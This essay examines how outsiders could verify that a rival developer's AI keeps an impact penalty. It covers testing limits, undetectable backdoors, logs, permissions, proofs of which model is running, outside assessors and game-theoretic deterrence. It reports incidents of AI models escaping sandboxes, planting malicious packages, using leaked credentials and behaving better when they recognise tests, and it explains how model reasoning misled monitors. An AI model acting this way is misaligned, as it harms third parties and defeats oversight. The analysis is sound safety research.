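Other measures of impact are hard to check for a different reason. R compares the published closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange with the numbers there would have been if nobody had switched the AI on, and there is no way to look up that second set.

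If an audit might change B's behaviour, the penalty could lead A's system to leave poor evidence for it, just as it could lead an AI to write a worse safety report. A could exempt the audit records from the penalty, much as Armstrong and Levinstein exempt an AI's output, and produce them with equipment that the AI cannot touch.

Outsiders therefore have to examine how A built the system and what A allows it to do. Several kinds of evidence could help:

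| Evidence | What outsiders need access to | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | The system itself | How rarely it causes side effects on tasks like the test tasks |
| Inspection of the penalty and training | Code, data and training records | That A trained the system to limit its impact |
| Action logs | Complete records that the system cannot alter | What the system did |
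| Enforced permissions | The software and hardware that enforce them | What the system can do directly |
| Proof of the model's identity | A fingerprint of the model and a proof for each reply | That customers get the model that inspectors tested |
| Formal proofs | Code and precise definitions | That a program has a stated property, under stated assumptions |

### Behavioural tests

Tests are the easiest evidence to get, because anyone who can use the system can run them. In a simulated office, a tester can run the same week twice, once with the system on and once with it off, and compare the results.

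If the system causes a harmful side effect on each task with probability p, the chance that n independent tests find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. This bound is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests with no side effects, p could still be 0.03%. If customers give the system 10 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 3,000 incidents a day.

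The true number of incidents might be zero, but it would take 30 million clean tests to lower the upper bound to one a day. If a single failure could be catastrophic, that bound is far too weak. Bounding the chance of any failure in a year below 1% would take about a trillion clean tests.

This calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves better in those, only 1,000 of the 10,000 tests are informative, and the bound rises to 30,000 incidents a day. If it recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. Outsiders do not know what share of tests it recognises, and the developer may not either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

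Results also vary widely between tests. In the office tasks mentioned earlier, 15.2% of runs included unauthorised changes. Anthropic reports two other measurements in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026. In one, each model had a security exercise it could solve only by going beyond the permitted targets. In the other, each had a software task it could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

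| Claude model | Security exercises with a severely harmful action | Software tasks with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in testing, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone. An inspector who saw only the sandbox results would have thought it very well behaved. If those results came from 150 runs, the number Anthropic used for the security exercise, the true rate of escape attempts could still be as high as 2%.

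These figures may exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. In the security exercise, the newer models did serious harm only after writing that they thought the environment was fake, which it was. So a model that recognises a test can look worse than it is, as well as better.

Unwanted side effects also occur outside tests. Claude Opus 4.6 sent some emails without permission and, during internal use at Anthropic, aggressively collected the digital tokens that give access to other systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In a June progress report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates incidents like these by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it was. The first rating is close to a measure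 of footprint, but it can include only incidents that somebody noticed.

### What the test escapes of 2026 revealed

Anthropic's September assessment is mainly about four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It did this only to finish its exercise, and an impact penalty is supposed to prevent this kind of side effect.

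Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of anything this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Audits of a low-footprint system could fail the same way, because inspectors can test only the situations they think of.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July. The company at first saw them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, it behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Inspectors should therefore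 be slow to accept a system's own account of why it did something.

Better isolation would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### Inspecting the penalty and the training

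An inspector who reads developer A's training code can see what A was aiming for. Armstrong and Levinstein think their formula makes an AI relatively transparent, because the task score can be simple and the purpose of the penalty is clear. The inspector would check that μ, the weight on the penalty, is not zero, then examine the three parts of the problem Naiff and Goel distinguish: the baseline, the measure of impact and the AI's model of the world. The developer should also list everything the penalty exempts.

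The world model is the hardest part to check, because the AI calculates R from its own forecasts. Suppose a plan would earn u = 0.95 and have a true impact of 0.5, but the AI forecasts an impact of only 0.01. With μ at 10, the AI scores the plan at 0.85 instead of −4.05 and goes ahead, even though it uses exactly the formula A promised.

The inspector could compare the AI's forecasts with what happens, but half of those forecasts describe a world in which the AI is off, so they can't be checked while it is running. The inspector could partly solve this by leaving the AI off on randomly chosen days and checking whether those days differ from the others as the AI predicted. This would reveal mistakes about quick, local effects, but not about slow or global ones.

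Even a perfect formula doesn't prove that the system follows it. Today's leading models learn their behaviour from examples and rewards, so outsiders who find the penalty in the code learn only that A rewarded low impact. The system may have learned something slightly different, such as avoiding only the changes that A's training happened to measure. Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of its models' biased reasoning and found no single cause, and outsiders with a few weeks' access would probably do no better.

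An inspection also goes out of date. A could retrain the system the day after the inspectors leave, or the system could change itself. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that modifies the part of itself that estimates R. They argue that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but they do not find this fully reassuring.

Inspectors also have to check what the system builds, since it can avoid a penalty on gaining power by building a second AI. Naiff and Goel report that this loophole does not work against a penalty on losing abilities. Turner's method includes both penalties, so the extra check is needed only for the penalty on gaining power, which is meant to prevent a takeover.

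### Backdoors that no inspector can find

The inspections described so far look mainly for mistakes, but a dishonest developer could deliberately build a system whose restraint switches off when it receives a secret signal. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that inspectors cannot always find such backdoors. Their proofs concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or refused.

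Inspectors who can only run the classifier have no realistic chance of finding the backdoor. The developer can make it respond only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which requires the developer's secret key to produce. If forging signatures is as hard as cryptographers believe, no feasible number of tests will find an input on which the classifier differs from an honest one. The 3/n bound on the failure rate is still correct, because the classifier practically never fails on ordinary inputs, but it offers no protection against someone who holds the key and can choose the input.

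Complete access may not be enough either. For certain simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor from an inspector who has the finished model and all its training data. The developer runs the standard training procedure on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. This proof also depends on a cryptographic assumption. If the assumption holds, no inspection method can work for every kind of model. But the proof does not cover the large networks that AI companies now train, so inspecting those could still be worthwhile.

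An inspector could defeat that second kind of attack by supplying the random numbers and checking that training used them. But the inspector would have to be there before training started, which is much harder to arrange than auditing a finished system.

### Logs and enforced permissions

Logs show what a system did only if they are complete and somebody reads them properly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own logs of the security exercises and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material that METR, an outside organization, had requested, it found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. The request therefore helped before METR had read any of the records. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

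Misleading explanations in the logs can also mislead an AI that reads them. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. An inspector measuring a system's footprint should probably start with the actions alone.

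Permissions are better evidence than logs in one respect, because they limit what a system can do regardless of its goals. Developer A might let its drug-discovery system read one laboratory's data, write to one report file and connect to nothing else. An inspector can confirm these limits without a theory of impact or any understanding of the model. The inspector then knows that the system has no direct way to take over other companies' servers.

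But permissions depend on enforcement, which can fail. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass restrictions and use all of their users' permissions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

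Simple limits, such as leaving a computer without a network cable, are easier to verify than limits that depend on judging each action correctly. The automatic mode of Anthropic's coding product, for example, uses a classifier to approve or block each action. In the company's reconstruction, the classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of an unreleased research model's, perhaps because that model's attack looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

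Strict permissions do not limit what people do after reading the system's report, and they rule out many jobs that customers would pay for.

### Proving which model is running

Once inspectors have approved a model, A could secretly give its customers a different one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic and outside collaborators built to detect such substitutions. The developer publishes a mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches a cryptographic proof to a reply. Anyone can then check, without seeing the weights, that the fingerprinted model produced the reply.

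Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Making the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. If A had to prove its replies to all 10 million daily tasks, the proofs would fill about 190 terabytes a day.

Spot checks would take much less computation. Suppose A substitutes another model in one task out of every thousand. If an inspector picks 3,000 tasks at random after A has committed to its replies, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. A single processor could check the proofs for those tasks in about 14 hours.

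FlashProve is not ready to prove to outsiders that a system is low-footprint. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which is under a thousand words, whereas each run in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 hours or more of work. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains that FlashProve also covers only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no randomness, so ordinary replies may differ from what it can prove. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every point. An honest developer could therefore fail the strictest check.

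A better fingerprinting method would still show only which model is running. An unrestrained model can have a fingerprint too. And the same model, with the same fingerprint, may have a small footprint when it can write to one file and a large one when it can use the internet.

### What formal proofs can cover

Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that FlashProve's protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights secret. This is very strong evidence about the protocol, but the team does not promise that the versions in the paper, the Lean code and the running software all match. Neither the fast checking program nor the program that makes the proofs has a formal guarantee.

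A could formally prove that parts of its own system work as intended, for example that its permission software never passes a request to the open internet, or that its training code calculates u − μR correctly. Both are statements about programs, but to prove that the system hardly changes the world, A would also need a mathematical description of everything the system could affect. If that description left out financial markets, the system could still crash a market even if the theorem were true.

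Computing overhead is another obstacle. Help Net Security reports a typical overhead of about 72 times for proving replies. If proving a training run had the same overhead, a proof for a 100-day run would occupy the same chips for almost 20 years.

### Assessors inside the companies

Most of this evidence requires access that only the developer can give. During 2026 AI companies began to let outside assessors in. METR began with a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Later arrangements differed in what the assessors could see and how far the company controlled what they published:

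| Arrangement in 2026 | What the assessors could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Could redact, and the assessors could not disclose the redactions |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risk, published in October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could redact or veto the review |
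| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, August to October | Extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, announced in October | Access like an employee's | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto |
| Four groups at OpenAI, announced in November | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

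The October review shows that outsiders' conclusions depend heavily on what they can read. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They judged that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the public version omitted led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic did not use its right to redact or veto any of this.

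Limited ability is a poor basis for long-term trust because models improve. It would not reassure B in the running example, where A's system is as capable as B's own.

METR saw far more in its 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public saw less of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, though it thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. However, according to a German version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR acknowledged in the summary that the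 public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

Some critics doubt that judgement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. However, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models.

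"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Reading the 9.2 million suspicious transcripts at one a minute would have taken six people about 13 years. In practice the assessors need an AI to do most of the reading, so outsiders have to trust that AI too.

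### What a sceptical rival would still lack

A friendly auditor mainly wants to know whether A has made a mistake, but B has to consider whether A is lying. Suppose an inspection exposes a dishonest developer 80% of the time and always clears an honest one. If the auditor initially sees a 1% chance that A is dishonest, a clean result lowers that to 0.2%. If B starts at 50%, the same result lowers its estimate only to 17%. To bring B's estimate down to 1%, the inspection would have to expose dishonest developers 99% of the time, which may be impossible when the deception is a well-made backdoor.

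B would also want inspectors that A did not choose, access to the redacted pages, and assurance that A isn't running a second, unrestrained system on its other chips. None of the 2026 arrangements offers a rival any of this. They were designed to reassure the public and governments, and may do that quite well.

A has good reasons to refuse. Its training code and data would show B how to build a better system. Its logs contain its customers' unpublished drug compounds, and a description of its security would help a thief. The Straits Times notes that AI companies already worry that outside evaluators might take secrets to competitors. During the OpenAI pilot, the two researchers worked on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building. A would set much stricter rules for inspectors sent by B, if it let them in at all.

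A could provide some of the evidence while revealing less. It could publish the design of its penalty, as suggested earlier, and show inspectors its permission system without showing them the model. FlashProve hides a model's weights but reveals its architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof might leak something about the weights. A neutral inspector could see everything and tell B only whether A had passed. B would then have to trust the inspector without being able to check why A passed.

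Disclosure can also do harm even when it succeeds. In the original race model described earlier, the risk of disaster rose when the teams learned how capable their rivals were. An inspection that convinced B of A's restraint might also reveal that A was only slightly ahead, which might lead B to race.

Even with complete access, B would learn only about the present. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, considering a case where the United States wants to convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Those countries might believe that its current leaders mean well but worry that those leaders will be replaced or change their minds. They might also doubt that restraint under today's pressures predicts how the United States would act with far more power.

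B has the same worries about a company. A could get a new chief executive, or its current one could discover that dropping the penalty would win the whole market. A can change μ from 10 to 0 in a moment, so B could not tell from a certificate issued after last month's inspection whether A's system has an impact penalty today.

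## How much detection and trust an agreement needs

B can never be certain that A's system still has its impact penalty. An agreement may work anyway, as long as each side expects to lose more by breaking it than it could gain. The amount of checking needed depends mostly on how tempting it is to cheat and how quickly the other side can respond.

### What each side stands to gain

Gan works this out for the leading country and the follower described earlier. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. Each then keeps to the pause or secretly breaks it:

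| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

In these payoffs, survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose the values for illustration, and no evidence shows how much governments value control.

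This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0 each.

Now suppose inspectors look for secret programmes. Let m be the rate at which they would find one, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). Write C for the payoff from mutual restraint, T for a successful secret advance and R for a race (not the impact penalty this time). If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

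C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T

This rearranges to e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R). Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ ξ, where

ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)) = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

So ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. Monitoring also costs each country ηm, with η = 27 in the example, and a country will sign only if C − ηm is at least R. The agreement can therefore hold only if

ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

The level of monitoring, m, must be high enough to deter cheating but low enough that both countries will accept it. With a 12-month window, m has to lie between 0.032 and 0.056. At 0.032, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than a race.

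### Why a 32% chance of detection can deter

At the lower figure, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme. They would have a 32% chance of finding it within the 12-month window, so an attempted breakout would succeed 68% of the time.

A country deciding whether to cheat compares the possible results with the payoff of 2.5 it already gets from the agreement. Cheating successfully raises that payoff by 0.7, to 3.2, and getting caught lowers it by 1.5, to 1.0. Cheating therefore breaks even at a 68% chance of success, so a country that already does well under the agreement has little reason to try it.

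Deterrence protects people only from governments that have the assumed payoffs and calculate correctly. If a government values a successful breakout at 5 instead of 3.2, deterring it requires a 62.5% chance of detection. Inspectors cannot observe how much a government values winning. If a government miscalculates and cheats anyway, the odds are still two to one in its favour.

Preventing breakouts is much more expensive than deterring them. To keep a breakout's chance of success below 10%, inspectors would need to average ln(10)/12 = 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as deterrence requires. That would cost each country 5.2, but the whole gain from cooperating is 1.5. With the most monitoring both countries would pay for, they would have a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time.

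Even adequate monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each country expects the other to break the agreement, each does better by breaking it too, so a race remains a stable outcome after they sign.

### Why agreements have a clock

During a pause the visible gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep installing chips. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power and needs less time to catch up. In Gan's calibration, the follower's catch-up time sets the response window:

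| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept the inspections needed. The two limits on m meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months.

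If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. After that, the assumed 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot hold even on the first day.

Response time matters almost as much. Cooperation lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme, but only until month 10.9 if it needs two. A treaty that requires inspectors to detect cheating within a year would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, because a programme that began in month 12 would overtake the leader in under nine months.

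Countries can make cooperation last longer by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check it. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and in the example it extends cooperation to month 25.5.

Similar rivals have less time for an agreement. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, no agreement between them could start, though at half that cost one could. If the two are also equally capable, the outcome depends on how large a lead is decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if it takes a 12-month lead, but never starts if six months is enough. A and B in the running example are equals, so theirs is one of the harder cases.

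All these dates are based on the assumption that overtaking the other country's frozen programme is decisive. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day still finishes second, even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. If all that matters is who finishes first, the follower has much less reason to cheat. The shrinking window therefore matters most when a temporary lead is valuable in itself, such as when a country could use it to attack.

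### Who would answer a breach

Detection deters only if someone responds to it. A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty likewise treated having timely countermeasures as a requirement separate from collecting information.

In Gan's example, the threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. Restarting adds 1.2 for the recovered share of control, then subtracts 0.6 for development and 0.2 for the extra risk to the country's survival.

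The leader's threat to restart the race becomes less believable as racing becomes more dangerous. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's two-country simulations, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart. No amount of monitoring would deter the follower until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work. Rising monitoring costs then end the agreement at month 10.4. Lower danger also weakens the agreement, because cooperation is then worth less. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the agreement fails almost at once unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

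A low-footprint AI makes it even harder to respond to a breach. Suppose A promises never to lift its system's limit, and inspectors discover that B has removed its own. The impact penalty discourages A's system from stopping B. If A cannot respond in another way, B gets 3.2 whether or not anyone detects the breach, compared with 2.5 from cooperating, so monitoring would not deter B.

People therefore have to make the threat. A's staff could keep the ability to build or release an unrestrained system, or a government could cut off B's chips, fine it or shut its data centre. A penalty from outside can be better than a threat to race. If the penalty left a caught cheat with a payoff of zero instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and nobody would have to build another dangerous system. But a government can penalise only companies within its reach. Against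 a foreign state, it may have little besides sanctions and its own AI programme.

If A alone controls the switch, B has a new reason to worry, because A could use it to breach the agreement as well as to respond to a breach. A could instead give the switch to a government, or require several parties to approve its use. In Gan's example, each added month of delay makes the agreement last about four months less, so the safeguard can't be very slow.

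An agreement about footprint also gives each side less warning than a pause. In a pause, a country that cheats has to do months of secret research before it gets ahead. If A and B may both run powerful systems with an impact penalty, B already has a powerful system and only needs to remove the penalty. If that gave A one month to respond and the payoffs were the same, inspectors would have to make at least 0.38 findings a month. Each country would pay for that only if monitoring cost a seventh of what Gan assumes. If the advantage came immediately, no amount of monitoring would be enough.

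Developers could lengthen the window by agreeing to limit their systems' capabilities as well as their footprint. They could also enforce the limits with separate hardware that takes weeks to replace and reports any tampering.

What outsiders need to establish depends on what they want the agreement to do:

| Purpose | What they must verify | How likely it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance: B holds back because it believes A does | A's limit is in force now, and A has no unrestrained system elsewhere | Above 50% in the assurance game described earlier |
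| Deterrence: B holds back because cheating does not pay | Inspectors would find a breach in time, and somebody would respond | 32% in Gan's example |
| Prevention: nobody can break the limit successfully | Inspectors would find every breach, including in hidden projects, before it does harm | Close to 100% if one breach could be catastrophic |

Deterrence needs the least certainty, but only if B fears the response. Reassurance requires evidence about A's system and can work without any threat. Prevention is the only one of the three that protects people from a developer that miscalculates or doesn't care.

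### How slow news keeps a race going

In Gan's game, a country has to detect that its rival has started again. Fudenberg and Koh study the opposite problem in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm wants its rival to notice that it has stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, as in the version described earlier, either can stop first and expect the other to follow.

If news that one firm has stopped takes time to reach its rival, the rival keeps developing in the meantime. The firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to disaster from the rival's work. If the delay is long enough, a firm loses more than it gains by stopping first. Racing forever then becomes a stable outcome, even though it makes disaster certain and both firms would prefer to stop together.

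Let λ be the yearly rate of disaster while anyone races, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r the discount rate. In the simplest version of the model, racing forever is stable if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values of λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, and time measured in years, the delay would have to exceed 15 years. A λ of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing, so stopping is very valuable even if the rival takes years to notice. At λ = 0.55, the critical delay is six years. Slow detection alone is therefore a minor obstacle in this version, as long as each firm knows that the other is rational.

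### Three zones of trust

The problem becomes more serious when each firm suspects that the other would never stop, whatever happened. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type". With the same values and an average delay of two years, there are three possibilities:

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race forever in every stable outcome |
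| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together on an agreed date or race forever, but neither will stop first |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first can pay, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever |

In the top zone, two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. If each firm thinks its rival is 50% likely to be rational, the chance is at most about 4%.

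These thresholds are low, again because the assumed danger is so high. Firms that see less danger need more trust. At λ = 0.6, the middle zone disappears, and the firms race forever unless each thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to be rational.

At some levels of trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make things worse before it helps. Suppose both firms have agreed to stop on 1 January, and each thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes three years to arrive, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped will run three more years of risk, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. If news takes one year, waiting adds little enough risk that both firms wait for proof. Since neither stops, neither gets that proof, and the race continues. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when the average delay falls below about six months,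 because a firm can then expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

In this example, a partial improvement from three years to one removes the only chance of stopping. This harm occurs only when trust is between roughly 7% and 12%. It is a good reason to avoid relying on slow inspections when trust is very low, but not a general argument against transparency.

These results also assume that a firm that stops can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that if it can, the threat to resume could make firms stop earlier or keep the race going longer. Being able to lift a limit could therefore help or harm an agreement.

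### What hidden capabilities do to an agreement

In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can restart. Each can keep pace with safety knowledge and threaten to race forever if the other goes faster. When the danger is moderate, this threat keeps both firms at the safe pace without government enforcement, as long as each earns more that way than when both race.

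But the threat depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing, and companies have internal models that the public cannot see. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a lag L. Safety knowledge advances at speed g, so a firm that secretly races at speed 1 builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival can then start racing too, but the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster happens.

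The longest lag that the agreement can survive depends on the disaster rate, which is constant here whenever capability is ahead of safety. With the profit and safety values used earlier (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5) and a discount rate of 3, the agreement survives a lag of up to 0.09 units of time if the disaster rate is 0.6, and up to 0.61 units, about seven times as long, if it is 0.9. Below a rate of 0.5, no lag is short enough. At 1 or above, the firms can keep to the safe pace however long the lag is.

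Secrecy does the most damage when the firms think racing is only moderately dangerous. The firms can benefit from letting outsiders watch internal development, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators such as METR. This shortens the lag only if rivals promptly learn what the evaluators see, and a developer's redactions can prevent that.

A low-footprint agreement has to cover the systems developers use internally. Developer A could sell a restrained drug-discovery system and run an unrestrained one for its own research, and developer B would see only the product.

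### Signals that an aggressive developer would not copy

A developer can also try to earn trust by accepting a cost. In their work on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest sort costly signals by when a country pays and whether its later behaviour changes the bill:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a cost paid only after breaking the promise | A public commitment that puts a country's reputation at stake | A country with overwhelming power may not care about its reputation |
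| Sunk cost: paid now, whatever happens later | Spending heavily on safeguards | An aggressive country would pay too |
| Installment cost: paid later, whatever happens | Maintaining those safeguards for years | The same |
| Reducible cost: paid now and recovered by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | The assets may be worth too little compared with the gain from cheating |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint. Such a signal works only if a restrained country is more willing to send it than an aggressive one, but an aggressive country has more to gain from lulling its rivals, because it plans to dominate them later. B therefore learns little from the size of A's safety budget, since a developer that secretly planned to drop its limit would have good reason to spend as much.

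The other signals run into what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Powerful AI could make its owner so rich and strong that a penalty that looks huge today would seem trivial, so the penalty needs to be larger. Their type shift problem is the worry described earlier, that a country's leaders or their intentions will change, so the limit needs to outlast the people who set it.

Escrow deals with part of this. An independent party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps its promise. In Gan's game, suppose each country deposits something worth 0.7 and loses it by cheating, whether or not inspectors catch it in time. A successful secret advance is then worth 2.5, the same as cooperation, so a country gains nothing by cheating even without monitoring. With a deposit half that size, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 32% to 16%.

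A suitable deposit is hard to find. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, the owner can wait until then and cheat the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips kept somewhere the owner doesn't control. The owner could use them remotely for as long as it kept to the agreement, and the host could seize or destroy them if the owner broke it. An owner with very powerful AI might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do that while also attacking its rival.

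### Guarantees that remove the option

A foreclosure guarantee goes further than a signal by making the forbidden action difficult or impossible. A country could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, or AI that has them but reliably refuses to use them, even when its operator asks. A low-footprint system resembles the second kind, since it may be able to change the world a great deal but has an objective that discourages doing so.

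Rivals would have to verify that every powerful system they know about has the limit and that no other powerful systems exist. They would also need to know that a restrained system would not help build an unrestrained successor. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass the guarantee on to the next. They warn that such a requirement would be very hard to build in and could be dangerous, because a limit that nobody can remove might lock in a mistake.

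The most reassuring guarantee A could give B is that it can never lift its limit, but that would weaken deterrence. Gan's agreement works because A can threaten to lift its limit if B breaks the agreement, and the guarantee would remove that threat.

The idea of an "active shield", which Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, suggests a way to reduce this conflict. An active shield is a weapon built to limit or prevent its use in attack, for example by firing only in response to aggression. A could similarly put its unrestrained capacity behind a lock that opens only when independent inspectors confirm a breach by B. B would no longer have to trust A's intentions, but both sides would have to trust the inspectors and the lock. A false alarm would release the system that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Gan's game doesn't include this danger because all findings in the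 game are true.

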